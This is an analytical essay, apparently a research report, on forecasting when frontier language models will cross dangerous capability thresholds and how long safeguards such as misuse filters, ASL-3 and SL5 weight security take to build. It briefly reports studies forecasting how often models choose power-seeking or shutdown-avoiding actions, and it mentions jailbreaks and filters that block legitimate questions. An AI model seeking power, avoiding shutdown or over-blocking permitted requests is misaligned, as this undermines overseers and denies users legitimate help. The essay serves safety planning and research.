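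"Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities" tested six forecasting methods on 38 existing models and six ordinary benchmarks before predicting how well AI agents would perform. The typical error for the best models of each period ranged from 8 to 20 percentage points, depending on the method. Predicting scores directly from training compute gave an error of about 12 points. For the agent forecasts, the paper used a method with an error of about 9.5 points. This method uses a model's release date to predict how highly people will rate its answers, then converts that rating into a benchmark score.

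These forecasts for January 2026 were published in February 2025. The higher figures assume more effort to improve the models' performance with better prompts and tools.

| Benchmark | Forecast with little effort | Forecast with more effort |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | 54% | 87% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% |
| RE-Bench (1 = human expert) | 0.73 | – |

They also estimated when agents would reach high scores. Their best guess for 90% on Cybench with more effort was December 2026, with a 95% interval from April 2026 to April 2029. Their best guess for the level of a human expert on RE-Bench was also December 2026, but the interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033. Such wide intervals would make it hard to schedule a nine-month security upgrade. Pimpale and colleagues warned that they had few models to work with, that they tested some forecasts only about two months ahead, and that their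 forecasts might be too low because of new methods of training models to reason.

This work shows that researchers can make specific, checkable forecasts of skills that matter for safety. But it extrapolates from the industry's progress over time, while OpenAI used small models to predict the performance of a particular large one. A developer planning an unusually large training run could not rely on a trend based on release dates to reflect the extra compute.

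### Forecasts of rare harmful outputs

Researchers have also forecast how often a trained model will do something harmful. A model that refuses a dangerous request in 1,000 tests may still comply once in a million, and popular models receive far more requests than that. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) used small sets of tests to predict the worst result in much larger ones.

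For each request, researchers measured the probability that the model would produce a harmful answer, even if it usually refused. The highest of these probabilities rose as they tried more requests, and its negative logarithm followed a power law in the number of requests. This is the same form as OpenAI's coding formula, with the number of requests in place of compute.

Suppose the most effective of 100 requests gets a harmful answer 0.1% of the time, and the most effective of 1,000 gets one 1% of the time. The negative natural logarithm of this rate falls from 6.9 to 4.6, or by a third. If it falls by a third with each further tenfold increase in requests, the most effective of 100,000 will get a harmful answer about 13% of the time. The developer can forecast this risk even if every answer in its own tests was harmless.

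Jones and colleagues tested the method on Anthropic models, using requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Their forecasts for the most effective request were within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 requests to predict the worst of 90,000. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. They also forecast how often a model would choose actions such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown in multiple-choice questions. Their forecasts of the highest probability of such a choice were off by an average of 5 percentage points, but by 14 points when the test set had contained no clear warning.

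The forecasts assume that future requests will resemble the test requests. Real attackers change their approach when one fails, and Jones and colleagues did not test for this. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimates how often models will use extreme amounts of computing resources, and its results varied substantially with the kind of prompt as well as the model.

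Measuring rare outputs now takes fewer samples. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a method that alters a model to make harmful answers more common, then corrects for the change. The method can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples, whereas 500 ordinary samples would usually contain no harmful answers.

These methods could help a developer decide whether a finished model is safe to release. They need the model itself, so a developer can't use them before training to decide whether to start work on security. They also mostly measure how often a model does something it can already do. A model trained to refuse may give dangerous instructions once in 10,000 attempts because its refusals occasionally fail, while a small model may succeed at a task once in 10,000 attempts because it barely has the ability. Only the second rate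 resembles the pass rates that OpenAI extrapolated to GPT-4.

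## Capability gained after pre-training

The fourth premise is that a forecast of the base model, the model at the end of pre-training, still applies to the system people use. That system has gone through post-training and can use tools, take time to reason and make repeated attempts.

GPT-4's exam results fit the premise well. On the multiple-choice sections, the base model averaged 73.7% and the post-trained model averaged 74.0%. OpenAI concluded that the model's exam ability came mainly from pre-training. Scores on individual exams changed more. Post-training raised the chemistry score from 58.3% to 71.7% and lowered the microeconomics score from 90.0% to 76.7%, though the latter is a drop of only four answers on a 30-question exam.

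This comparison left out written answers because the base model is worse at following instructions and OpenAI could not test the two models fairly. It also covered only one kind of post-training, in which people judged the model's answers. That training probably changes how a model responds more than it helps the model solve harder problems.

### How reasoning models broke the link

Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 from 2024, learn to work through a problem at length before answering. In its 2025 safety framework, OpenAI wrote that advances in reasoning can "unlock new capabilities without as much training as the previous paradigm". OpenAI gave this as a reason for releasing better models more often.

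Much of the improvement comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training makes its successful attempts more likely. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) typically gave a model 48 maths problems at a time and had it try each one 16 times. A program checked the answers, and training adjusted the model's parameters to favour the correct attempts. The model learned nothing from a problem if all 16 attempts failed, so the method needs a base model that sometimes succeeds.

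Reinforcement learning can take little compute compared with pre-training. Khatri and colleagues note that DeepSeek's R1-Zero used 100,000 GPU-hours (hours of running one chip) for reinforcement learning, or 3.75% of its pre-training compute. With the illustrative constants used earlier for GPT-4's loss, 3.75% more pre-training compute would lower the loss by less than 0.001. A forecaster who looked only at total compute would have almost no reason to expect a change in ability.

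This training can also be quick. A run of 100,000 GPU-hours takes just over four days on 1,000 chips. A developer usually needs much longer to design the training and collect the problems, but the final run may leave almost no time to prepare a safeguard.

### Repeated attempts and longer reasoning

A system can also improve while the model's parameters stay the same. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

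1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With a 10% pass rate, the chance that all ten attempts fail is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so the chance of at least one success is about 65%.

| Pass rate per attempt | At least one success in 10 attempts | At least one success in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% |
| 10% | 65.1% | Over 99.9% |

To benefit from repeated attempts, the user has to recognise the correct answer. A programmer can run tests on ten candidate programs, but someone with ten untested recipes for a chemical is no better off than with one. It also has to be easy to try again after a failure. An attacker can try many times against a copy of a program on their own computer, but a failed attack on a real network may alert its defenders.

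The formula applies to one problem at a time, so using a benchmark's average pass rate in it can give a badly misleading result. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tested a base model from the Qwen family on a planning task called BoxNet, where it succeeded on 3.8% of single attempts. If every problem had that pass rate, 1,024 attempts at each would almost certainly solve them all, but the model solved only 34.0%. It had a reasonable chance on some problems and almost none on the rest. To forecast the benefit of repeated attempts, a developer therefore needs to know how pass rates vary across problems, which OpenAI's average log pass rate for GPT-4 did not show.

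Longer reasoning uses extra compute within a single attempt. The model can break a problem into steps, check its work and change its approach. Khatri and colleagues raised the limit on how much a model could write during reinforcement learning from about 14,000 tokens to 32,000. The model with the higher limit improved more slowly at first but eventually overtook the other.

### Tools and teams of agents

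Tools let a model do things it does badly or can't do by predicting text alone. It can run a program to multiply two large numbers, look up a fact that was not in its training data, or test an attack and read the error message. In OpenAI's framework, one test for the Critical level in cybersecurity is whether a "tool-augmented model" can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. A forecast of the base model's performance without tools doesn't establish whether the model could do this with them.

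A team of agents can divide a task or check one another's work. Suppose one agent solves a problem 10% of the time, and a second agent accepts 90% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones. If the first agent tries up to ten times, stopping when the second accepts an answer, the team delivers a correct answer about 51% of the time. That is five times the first agent's rate alone, though a perfect checker would raise it to 65%. A forecast of the team's performance therefore has to account for the checker's ability as well as the solver's.

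Most of these additions raise ability, so a forecast that ignores them will usually be too low. Anyone who steals the model's weights can use these additions too. But post-training does not improve everything. When Cheng and colleagues trained a Qwen model and a Google Gemma model on the same maths problems, both got better at maths, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse.

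### Whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches a model new abilities or makes it use existing ones more reliably. If it only improves reliability, a developer could estimate what the finished model will do by sampling the base model many times and counting the problems it solves at least once.

Results from Cheng and colleagues partly support this approach. On BoxNet, reinforcement learning raised the Qwen model's single-attempt success rate from 3.8% to 9.9%, still far below the 34.0% of problems the base model solved when given 1,024 attempts. But the trained model solved 51.0% in 1,024 attempts, so sampling the base model would have underestimated what a persistent user could get from the trained one. In maths, when both had 1,024 attempts, the trained models did worse than the base model more often than they did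 better.

In a controlled experiment reported in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small models on records of human chess games, then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes brought out correct moves to which the model had given a probability below 5%, but it also strengthened some wrong moves. Sampling a base model many times is therefore a useful way to get early warning of what it may do after further training, but developers should not treat the results as an upper limit.

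### Forecasting the gains from reinforcement learning

The case for the fourth premise is that developers can forecast gains from post-training too. Khatri and colleagues made the largest test of this for reinforcement learning, using more than 400,000 GPU-hours in total. They fitted an S-shaped curve,

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M / C)^B)

where R is the pass rate, C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, R₀ is the starting pass rate and A is the ceiling. M is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. With their fitted B of 1.7, a model makes 76% of its possible gain by twice that compute and 91% by four times.

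The researchers fitted the curve to an 8-billion-parameter model's results between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours and extended it to 100,000. The predicted ceiling was 64.5%, and the actual run levelled off near 65%. Three repetitions of a smaller run suggested a margin of error of about 2 percentage points. For a larger model, they fitted the curve up to 16,000 GPU-hours, and the extended curve closely matched the results up to 45,000.

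The predicted ceiling depended heavily on the choice of curve. A power law fitted to the same part of the 8-billion-parameter run gave a ceiling of 100%. Leaving out the results before 5,000 GPU-hours lowered this to 74%, while the S-shaped curve still gave 64.5%.

This is a good result, but the forecast was much easier than OpenAI's. The gap in compute was twofold for one model and about threefold for the other, compared with at least a thousandfold for GPT-4's coding performance. The test problems came from the same collection as the training problems. The forecast also required data from the first half of the run it was predicting. A developer using 1,000 chips who made the forecast at 50,000 GPU-hours would have about two days left before the run ended.

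Cheng and colleagues tried forecasting performance on other kinds of problems. They fitted curves to the first 200 steps of training and used them to forecast performance at step 350, after nearly twice the compute. The forecasts were reliable for maths but much less so for coding and planning. An S-shaped curve and a straight line (with compute on a logarithmic scale) often fitted the early results almost equally well, so those results gave little indication of which to trust. A model trained only on maths later stayed closer to the straight line, while one trained on maths and code levelled off in line with the S-shaped curve.

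Longer forecasts are possible in some settings. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) predicted the performance of game-playing agents trained with up to 100 times more compute. The game's own score did not extrapolate well, so they compared agents on the same set of levels, counted the higher scorer as the winner, and calculated Elo ratings, as in chess. This smoother measure made the forecast possible, as logarithms did for OpenAI. But they studied only two games and no language models, and they argued that scaling laws will not exist for every task.

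### Linking pre-training to the finished model

The chess experiment offers the most direct support for the fourth premise. Shen and colleagues found that a model's pre-training loss was a very good guide to its success rate after reinforcement learning, as long as every model received the same amount. They summarised the results in a formula,

score = f(L) + g(N, T) × log₁₀(C / C₀)

where L is the pre-training loss, N is the number of parameters, T is the number of pre-training tokens and C is the reinforcement learning compute. The first term is the score at a reference amount of compute, C₀. The function g gives the change in score for each tenfold change in compute, and it was larger for models pre-trained on more data. If a model scores 40% at the reference amount and g is 8 percentage points, a tenth of the reinforcement learning compute would give it 32%.

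A developer could combine this with a GPT-4-style forecast of loss to predict the finished model's performance before pre-training begins. The evidence comes from models with at most a billion parameters, though a language model trained on maths showed a similar pattern. The developer would also have to estimate f and g by running reinforcement learning on many smaller models, then use the same method on the large one.

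### Forecasting from other models

Other researchers have used existing models, which saves the cost of training a new series. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) relied on the tendency of scores on different benchmarks to rise together. They found that three measures, each combining the benchmark scores, captured about 97% of the variation in eight benchmarks across 77 base models. Within a family of models trained in the same way, the main measure rose steadily with the logarithm of compute, but families differed in how much ability they got from the same compute.

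They used the same approach to predict how well post-trained models would perform as agents from their scores on seven simpler benchmarks. They fitted the relationship to weaker models and tested it on the strongest. The typical error was about 1.4 percentage points for GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench, and about 6 points for GPT-4 on AgentBoard. Programming ability was especially important on both benchmarks. They also used weaker models to predict the gains stronger models would get from writing out their reasoning, or from giving five answers and keeping the most common one.

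These forecasts needed the target model's scores on the simpler benchmarks. A developer could use the forecasts to decide which expensive tests to run on a finished model. To plan a safeguard before training, the developer would first have to forecast all seven scores, and any errors would carry over into the agent forecast.

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* instead uses results from thousands of post-trained models to estimate the score that only 2% of models exceed at a given level of pre-training compute. For a base model trained with 10²⁴ operations, the estimate is 54% on the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark. This suits safety planning better than an average because a developer wants to know what good post-training could achieve. However, it does not show how much higher the most capable 2% of models score, and those models may matter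 most.

The researchers fitted these limits to models from one period and checked them against models from the next. On four of six benchmarks, the share of new models at or below the limit was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. But they checked only levels of compute that the earlier models had covered, so the result shows that the limits were stable over time but provides little evidence about whether they would hold for a model larger than any before it.

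Base models were already close to the limit on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU that mostly tests knowledge, but far below it in maths and following instructions. A forecast of the base model may therefore be a better guide to the finished model's knowledge of dangerous pathogens than to its ability to reason through a long cyberattack.

### When a new training method appears

All of these forecasts assume that the target model's developer will use methods like those behind the earlier results, but methods can change quickly. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* estimates the limit on models' scores on the hardest MATH problems. For models with 13 billion parameters, that limit rose from 3% for the earliest models in the data to 94% for the latest, so a developer relying on the old limit would have badly underestimated the new models. Some of the rise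 may come from more pre-training, because newer models of the same size often train on more text. But the limit for maths also kept rising when the researchers compared models by compute.

According to the paper, a forecaster would notice such a change when too many new models scored above the limit. If 500 models came out in a new period, about 10 should exceed the limit, and 50 would be a clear sign that it was out of date. The forecaster would see this only after someone had built and tested the better models.

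Even a small technical change can invalidate a forecast. Khatri and colleagues found that calculating the model's final layer with more precise numbers raised the estimated ceiling of one training method from 52% to 61%. A forecast that correctly predicted the old method's ceiling would have been 9 percentage points too low for the new one. The forecasts of Ruan and colleagues could fail in a similar way if a developer began training models directly on agent tasks, because agent scores could then rise while the seven simpler scores hardly moved.

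The fourth premise therefore holds only under certain conditions. A developer can extend a forecast from the base model to the finished system if it keeps the same post-training method, has tested that method on smaller models, and decides in advance how much compute and which tools the system will have. These conditions are hardest to meet when a new method is producing the fastest gains.

### Effective compute

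Effective compute is the amount of training compute that a reference method would need to match a model's performance. Researchers use it to compare models trained in different ways. If a new method needs 10²⁴ operations to train a model to a loss that the reference method reaches with 4 × 10²⁴, the model's effective compute is 4 × 10²⁴ operations.

This works fairly well when better algorithms only lower the pre-training loss. When ability has several sources, the answer depends on the task. Under OpenAI's coding formula with an illustrative exponent k of 0.2, a model that solves a problem 10% of the time would need about 4,500 times more training compute to solve it 65% of the time. Ten attempts with a perfect checker produce the same improvement. On a task with an exponent of 0.3, the ten attempts are equivalent to only about 270 times more compute. The extra attempts don't help if there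 is no way to recognise correct answers.

Ruan and colleagues ran into this problem when they expressed each model's ability as the compute a Llama 2 model would need to match it. They had to fit the conversion separately for each task, so one model can have several values. In principle, a model may have no value. For example, if a reference family's success rate levelled off at 14%, no amount of compute would let it match a model that scores 20%.

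The chess experiment shows that the number of attempts matters too. Shen and colleagues found that reinforcement learning consistently raised success on single attempts. For their larger models, however, it barely changed the chance of solving a puzzle within 16 attempts, and more pre-training was often the better use of compute. A developer that adds up pre-training and reinforcement learning at a fixed exchange rate will therefore overstate the model's ability in one of these cases or understate it in the other. A figure for effective compute is meaningful only if the developer states the task, the number of attempts and the tools it assumed.

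## Forecasting when a danger threshold will be crossed

The fifth premise is that timing errors are small compared with the lead time safeguards need. To have a safeguard ready in time, a developer has to predict how much compute a model will need to reach a dangerous score, as METR's template requires, and when someone will train that model. A curve good enough to forecast the score of a planned run, as OpenAI did for GPT-4, can be much too imprecise for these predictions.

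### Predicting a score and predicting a crossing

In the earlier example of OpenAI's coding formula, a model trained with a thousandth of the full run's compute has a typical pass rate of 13.7%, and the slope k is 0.20. Suppose the forecaster has measured that pass rate exactly but could be wrong about the slope by 10% in either direction. The table gives compute as a multiple of the full run's.

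| Slope k | Pass rate of the full run | Compute needed for 50% | Compute needed for 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.22 | 65% | 0.12 | 21 |
| 0.20 | 61% | 0.20 | 56 |
| 0.18 | 56% | 0.35 | 190 |

The forecasts of the full run's pass rate differ by only 9 percentage points, but the estimates of the compute needed to reach a given pass rate differ much more. They vary by a factor of about three for a 50% pass rate and by a factor of nine for 80%.

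The compute forecasts spread out because the pass rate rises slowly. Doubling the full run's compute would raise it from 61% to 65%, and near 80% a doubling adds only about 2 points. A small error in the score is therefore equivalent to a large error in compute. If y is the negative logarithm of the pass rate, rearranging the formula gives

C* / Cₛ = (yₛ / y*)^(1/k)

where Cₛ and yₛ belong to the small model and C* and y* to the threshold. A 10% error in k changes the logarithm of this ratio by about 10%, so the error grows with the distance between the small model and the threshold. Here a pass rate of 50% takes about 195 times the small model's compute, and 80% takes about 56,000 times.

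Often a developer needs only the easier forecast, which is whether its next run will cross the threshold. If that run is the full run, all three slopes put the model above a 50% threshold and below an 80% one. The answer is in doubt only for thresholds between 56% and 65%. This forecast is enough if the developer can build the safeguard between planning a run and finishing it. If the safeguard takes longer to build, the developer has to start before the run that needs it has been planned, and so needs to forecast when the threshold will be crossed.

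### From compute to months

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold each year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. At that rate, the uncertainty about the 50% threshold is 8 months. The 80% threshold would be crossed between 23 and 39 months after the first full-size run, a range of 16 months.

The growth rate is also uncertain. Epoch AI's 90% interval is fourfold to sixfold a year, which widens the range for the 80% threshold to 20 to 45 months. Growth could also slow. Lengthening training runs has supplied about a third of past growth, but Epoch AI expects runs longer than about nine months to be uneconomic, a limit that frontier developers would reach around 2027. The leading companies have also been increasing their compute faster than the world's total has grown, which Epoch AI thinks may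 become impossible within a few years. If growth fell to 2.5-fold a year, the rate at which sales of AI computing power are now rising, the 80% crossing would come 40 to 69 months after the full run.

The 10% slope error is an assumption, and real forecasts have been further off. Two of Bhagia and colleagues' benchmark forecasts were 10 and 11 points too low. On the illustrative curve, someone whose forecasts were always 10 points too low would expect models to reach 61% about 14 months later than they did. These calculations leave out better algorithms or post-training, which would make models cross the threshold sooner.

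In one respect, it is easier to predict the date when an ability will appear if it appears suddenly. If a success rate jumps from 10% to 60% over one doubling of compute, a forecaster who places the jump half a doubling too late could be badly wrong about a particular model's score but would miss the date by less than three months. However, it is hard to tell from small models that a jump is coming at all.

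### How long safeguards take

Some safeguards take little time to put in place. When someone finds a new jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to ignore its restrictions, Anthropic aims to strengthen its filters against it within days or weeks. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes one method, training the filter to block many variations of the attack written by a language model.

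The full set of protections took much longer. AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3, is Anthropic's standard for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological or similar weapons. It combines filters against misuse with security against theft of the weights. In its policy of September 2023, Anthropic wrote that it was already preparing these measures and expected them to require "substantial effort, investment, and planning". It activated them in May 2025, 20 months later. That interval is an imperfect measure of lead time, because some of the work began before the policy came out and the company might have worked faster if the danger had seemed nearer.

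ASL-3 is meant to stop criminals, terrorists and ordinary insiders, but not a government that specifically targets the company. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024) graded security from 1 to 5. Level 3 covers roughly the same attackers as ASL-3. Level 4 should stop most standard operations by leading state-backed groups, and may require changes to how companies set up data centres, because critical protections must be built into hardware. Level 5 should stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. RAND judged it "currently not possible" and recommended research into new hardware. It based the levels partly on interviews with 32 experts, who agreed fairly well about the lower levels but disagreed deeply about what levels 4 and 5 require.

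In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), co-leader of a task force on level 5, estimated that most leading developers were then between levels 2 and 3. The task force hoped to make level 5 available to American developers within three years, and Thiergart thought the effort was already "probably about three years late". The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on measures that developers must plan years ahead, such as constructing facilities and buying hardware. Epoch AI estimates that building a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years.

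| Safeguard | Approximate time needed |
|---|---|
| Strengthening a misuse filter against a new jailbreak | Days to weeks |
| Anthropic's ASL-3 protections | 20 months from published plan to activation |
| A new gigawatt-scale data centre | 2 years |
| Security level 5 | 3 years, as the task force's goal |

A timing range of 16 months is not small compared with a lead time of 20 months, so the fifth premise fails in its simple form. A developer can still use the forecast by planning for the early end of the range. If the crossing could come as early as month 23 and the safeguard takes 20 months, work has to start by month 3. The uncertainty is still a drawback, because the safeguard could be ready up to 16 months before anyone needs it.

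A more precise forecast would not change when a developer should start the slowest safeguards. A three-year project that starts today would finish after most of the forecast range has passed, so the developer should begin at once. The fastest safeguards can wait for a test result. Precision is most valuable for safeguards that take between about six months and two years, which include the upgrades that developers have already made.

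### The surprise of Claude Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview, a recent model, gives an idea of how large a timing error can be in practice. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organisations access to the model so that they could secure their software, in a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic considered the model's hacking ability too dangerous for a general release.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into a single index and compared Mythos Preview with the straight-line trend since early 2025. The benchmarks mostly measure exploitation, or turning a known software flaw into a working attack. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

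A developer that used this trend to schedule a nine-month upgrade would have completed only two months of work when the model arrived. At the upper end of the interval, it would not have started the upgrade.

The model's ability to find flaws was less surprising. After its release, the number of serious flaws recorded by 21 notable organisations was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing included up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so much of the rise may have come from extra searching. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited code library, found only one minor flaw with the model's help.

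The British government's AI Security Institute also reported a step up in performance, which was already improving rapidly, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The gains were clearest in multi-step simulated attacks. In *Claude Mythos #3*, thezvi argued that the model did not break the trend, given its larger size and the time that had passed. If so, a forecast based on compute might have been more accurate than one based on release dates. Nobody outside Anthropic can check this without the model's training compute and results from smaller versions.

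Epoch AI also compared two versions of the model and found that one from partway through development was close to GPT-5.5, while the version released in April was much stronger. A developer that had tested only the earlier version would have seen little cause for alarm.

Anthropic could respond quickly by limiting who used the model, but that does not protect the weights from theft.

Earlier forecasts have also often underestimated AI progress. *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a 2025 survey of AI risks, describes a 2021 contest in which professional forecasters predicted progress on two difficult benchmarks. AI improved much faster than they expected, and machine learning experts underestimated it even more. These predictions were mostly judgements rather than fitted curves, but a developer that relies on such judgements should not assume that early and late errors will balance out.

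### Testing at intervals

Instead of forecasting when a model will cross a danger threshold, a developer can test often enough that no model gets far past it unnoticed. In its 2023 framework, OpenAI promised to test for dangerous abilities as often as needed to catch any significant change, including whenever effective compute more than doubled or there was a major algorithmic breakthrough. On the illustrative curve, a doubling at full scale adds only 4 points to the pass rate, so a model could not get far past a threshold before the next test.

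This approach can fail when an ability doesn't improve smoothly. thezvi thought the main danger in OpenAI's approach was that the company might fail to anticipate a sudden change when anticipating it mattered most. Frequent testing also doesn't shorten the time it takes to build a safeguard.

Anthropic dealt with this in 2023 by designing its tests to give a warning before a model reached the level of ability that worried the company. It aimed for a buffer equivalent to a sixfold increase in effective compute. It promised to test after every fourfold increase, and at least every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and tools.

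The sixfold buffer was larger than the fourfold testing interval so that a model could not cross it between two tests. In the worst case, a model falls just short of the warning level at one test and has four times as much effective compute at the next. It is still below the real threshold by a factor of 6/4, or 1.5.

When tests are set by multiples of compute, the time between them grows as training goes on. In a six-month run at a steady pace, a quarter of the compute has been used after six weeks, and the next fourfold increase takes the remaining four and a half months. Anthropic's three-month rule would require a test in between. Under OpenAI's rule of testing at every doubling, the last interval would be the second half of the run, which is three months.

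Setting a buffer also requires a forecast, but a much shorter-range one. If the dangerous pass rate is 80%, the illustrative curve puts the warning level at 72.7%, the pass rate of a model with a sixth of the compute needed to reach 80%. Changing the curve's slope by 10% moves the warning level by less than a percentage point. A developer can therefore set the warning level fairly accurately even when it has little idea when the danger threshold will be crossed.

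The forecast of the crossing date also becomes more precise as models approach the threshold. The table assumes an exact measurement of the developer's latest model, the same 10% uncertainty about the slope, and fivefold growth in compute each year.

| Largest model measured | Expected time to reach 80% | Range |
|---|---|---|
| A thousandth of the full run | 30 months after the full run | 23 to 39 months |
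| The full run | 30 months after the full run | 27 to 33 months |
| A model with a sixth of the compute needed for 80% | 13 months after that model | 12 to 15 months |

Once the range has narrowed to three months, only about 13 months remain, less than the 20 months that ASL-3 took. In the worst case above, a factor of 1.5 remains, which gives the developer about three months at the industry's usual rate of growth, or about six weeks if it is halfway through a six-month run.

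Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, if a test gave a warning before the security measures were ready, the company would pause training until they were. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to pause. The buffer let Anthropic stop at a safe point and use the pause to finish the work. Pressure from competitors may make the promise to pause much harder to keep than a promise to run tests.

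The same policy required Anthropic to make an internal forecast of each model's abilities before training it, including the chance that it would reach the next safety level. But these forecasts were meant only to inform executives and the board, and Anthropic relied on the tests for its commitments. It has since replaced this policy, and the July 2026 version is organised around a safety roadmap and regular risk reports.

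Buffers also have to allow for gains after pre-training. Anthropic's 2023 definition of a dangerous model included one that could become dangerous with further training costing less than 1% as much as the original run. The reinforcement learning for DeepSeek's R1-Zero took 3.75% of its pre-training compute, so gains from training on that scale could have fallen outside the allowance. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) recommends forecasting how much better tools and more time to reason would improve a base model. It also suggests that developers watch public forums and code repositories for new techniques, because a released model can cross a threshold without further training.

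OpenAI's 2023 framework gives an imagined example of a safeguard triggered by a forecast. Staff discover a much better way of prompting a model and use it to update their scaling estimates. They then project that the next model will reach the Critical level in cybersecurity within six months, so OpenAI stops developing that model until safeguards are in place. Six months would be far too short for the larger security upgrades, so this forecast trigger also depends on a willingness to stop development.

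### Precursor abilities

Developers can also get an earlier warning by testing for simpler abilities that a model needs before it can acquire a dangerous one. Apollo Research's *Precursory Capabilities* (2025) calls these "but for" skills, because the dangerous action would be impossible without them. Apollo, which studies deception by AI models, proposes mapping the steps from basic skills to dangerous ones. Each step could then trigger a particular safeguard, and developers could tell government AI institutes when a model reaches it.

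Hacking shows both the value and the limits of this idea. An attacker has to find a flaw in a program and then exploit it. According to Epoch AI, models were already very good at finding flaws before Mythos Preview made its large advance in exploiting them. Skill at finding flaws could therefore have served as a precursor, and a developer that had begun its security work when models acquired that skill would have been better prepared. But the developer couldn't have told from the precursor alone whether skill at exploitation would follow in three months or three years. Even a skill that seems necessary may not be needed in every case, since an attacker who already knows of a flaw doesn't need a model to find one.

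To use a precursor ability to forecast when a dangerous one will appear, a developer has to estimate the time between the two. For a new danger, there are no earlier models in which to measure that gap, so the cautious course is to assume it is short. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) similarly recommends that staff on government projects report abilities well below the level of unacceptable risk, and that the reporting thresholds stay very conservative while the science of testing is immature.

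### Safeguards adopted early in 2025

In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI put safeguards in place before they had established that a model needed them, and neither cited a scaling law as the reason.

After releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February, Anthropic decided to apply stronger protections to its next frontier model, whether or not it had determined by then that the model needed them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was far enough below the weapons threshold to need only the ordinary protections. But it had improved somewhat on tasks related to biological weapons, and the pace of progress suggested that later models would soon be near or over the threshold. Anthropic wanted to have the stronger protections ready in time and to start finding and correcting their faults.

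That model was Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May. By then Anthropic also had direct evidence. Opus 4 clearly outperformed its predecessor on several weapons-related tests, including tasks about acquiring viruses, and some outside experts who tested it reported that it behaved qualitatively differently from any earlier model. Anthropic still could not tell whether the model had crossed the threshold. It explained in its announcement that its policy required the stronger protections unless it had established that a model was sufficiently far below the threshold. It added that it might remove the protections if later tests showed they were unnecessary.

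Anthropic used a forecast, based on one model's results and its general view of progress, to decide to start preparing, and it used tests of Opus 4 itself to decide that the protections should apply. The forecast looked only one model ahead and came about three months before the release. That was enough because most of the work was already under way. If Anthropic had waited until February 2025 to begin, the same forecast would have come much too late.

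In June 2025, OpenAI wrote in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* that it expected "upcoming AI models" to reach its High level, at which a model could meaningfully help a novice with basic training create a biological or chemical threat. OpenAI had judged its latest reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, to be below High in every category it tracked. It still gave o3 early versions of the new safeguards, including systems that monitor conversations and block risky answers. This let OpenAI improve the technology and the work of its human reviewers before it expected the risk to arrive.

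OpenAI had been testing models during training for signs of dangerous abilities and had consulted biosecurity experts. It had not finished its laboratory studies of what novices could do with a model's help, and it acknowledged that its assessments depended on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would make a weapon. It gave no probability or date. Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) reported that the company was also increasing its testing.

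OpenAI's decision in August to treat GPT-5's reasoning version as High in biology fits the forecast but does not prove it right, since a company can treat a model as High when it merely can't rule that level out. The same applies to Opus 4. If a developer acts on a forecast and then classifies the model cautiously, nobody learns exactly when the threshold was crossed, so the forecast's timing error is hard to measure.

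These cases are good evidence that companies can act early on uncertain forecasts, but they lend little support to the GPT-4 method. Both companies used tests of recent models and the general direction of progress to judge that the next model might be dangerous, and they did not need to know how many months or how much compute remained before the threshold.

### False alarms and late warnings

One objection to acting early is that false alarms waste effort. Anthropic's ASL-3 protections included more than 100 new security controls, and 5.2% of its employees worked in security or related roles. Its filters required extra computing power and sometimes blocked legitimate questions. RAND's experts disagreed most about the security measures that would reduce productivity and make collaboration harder.

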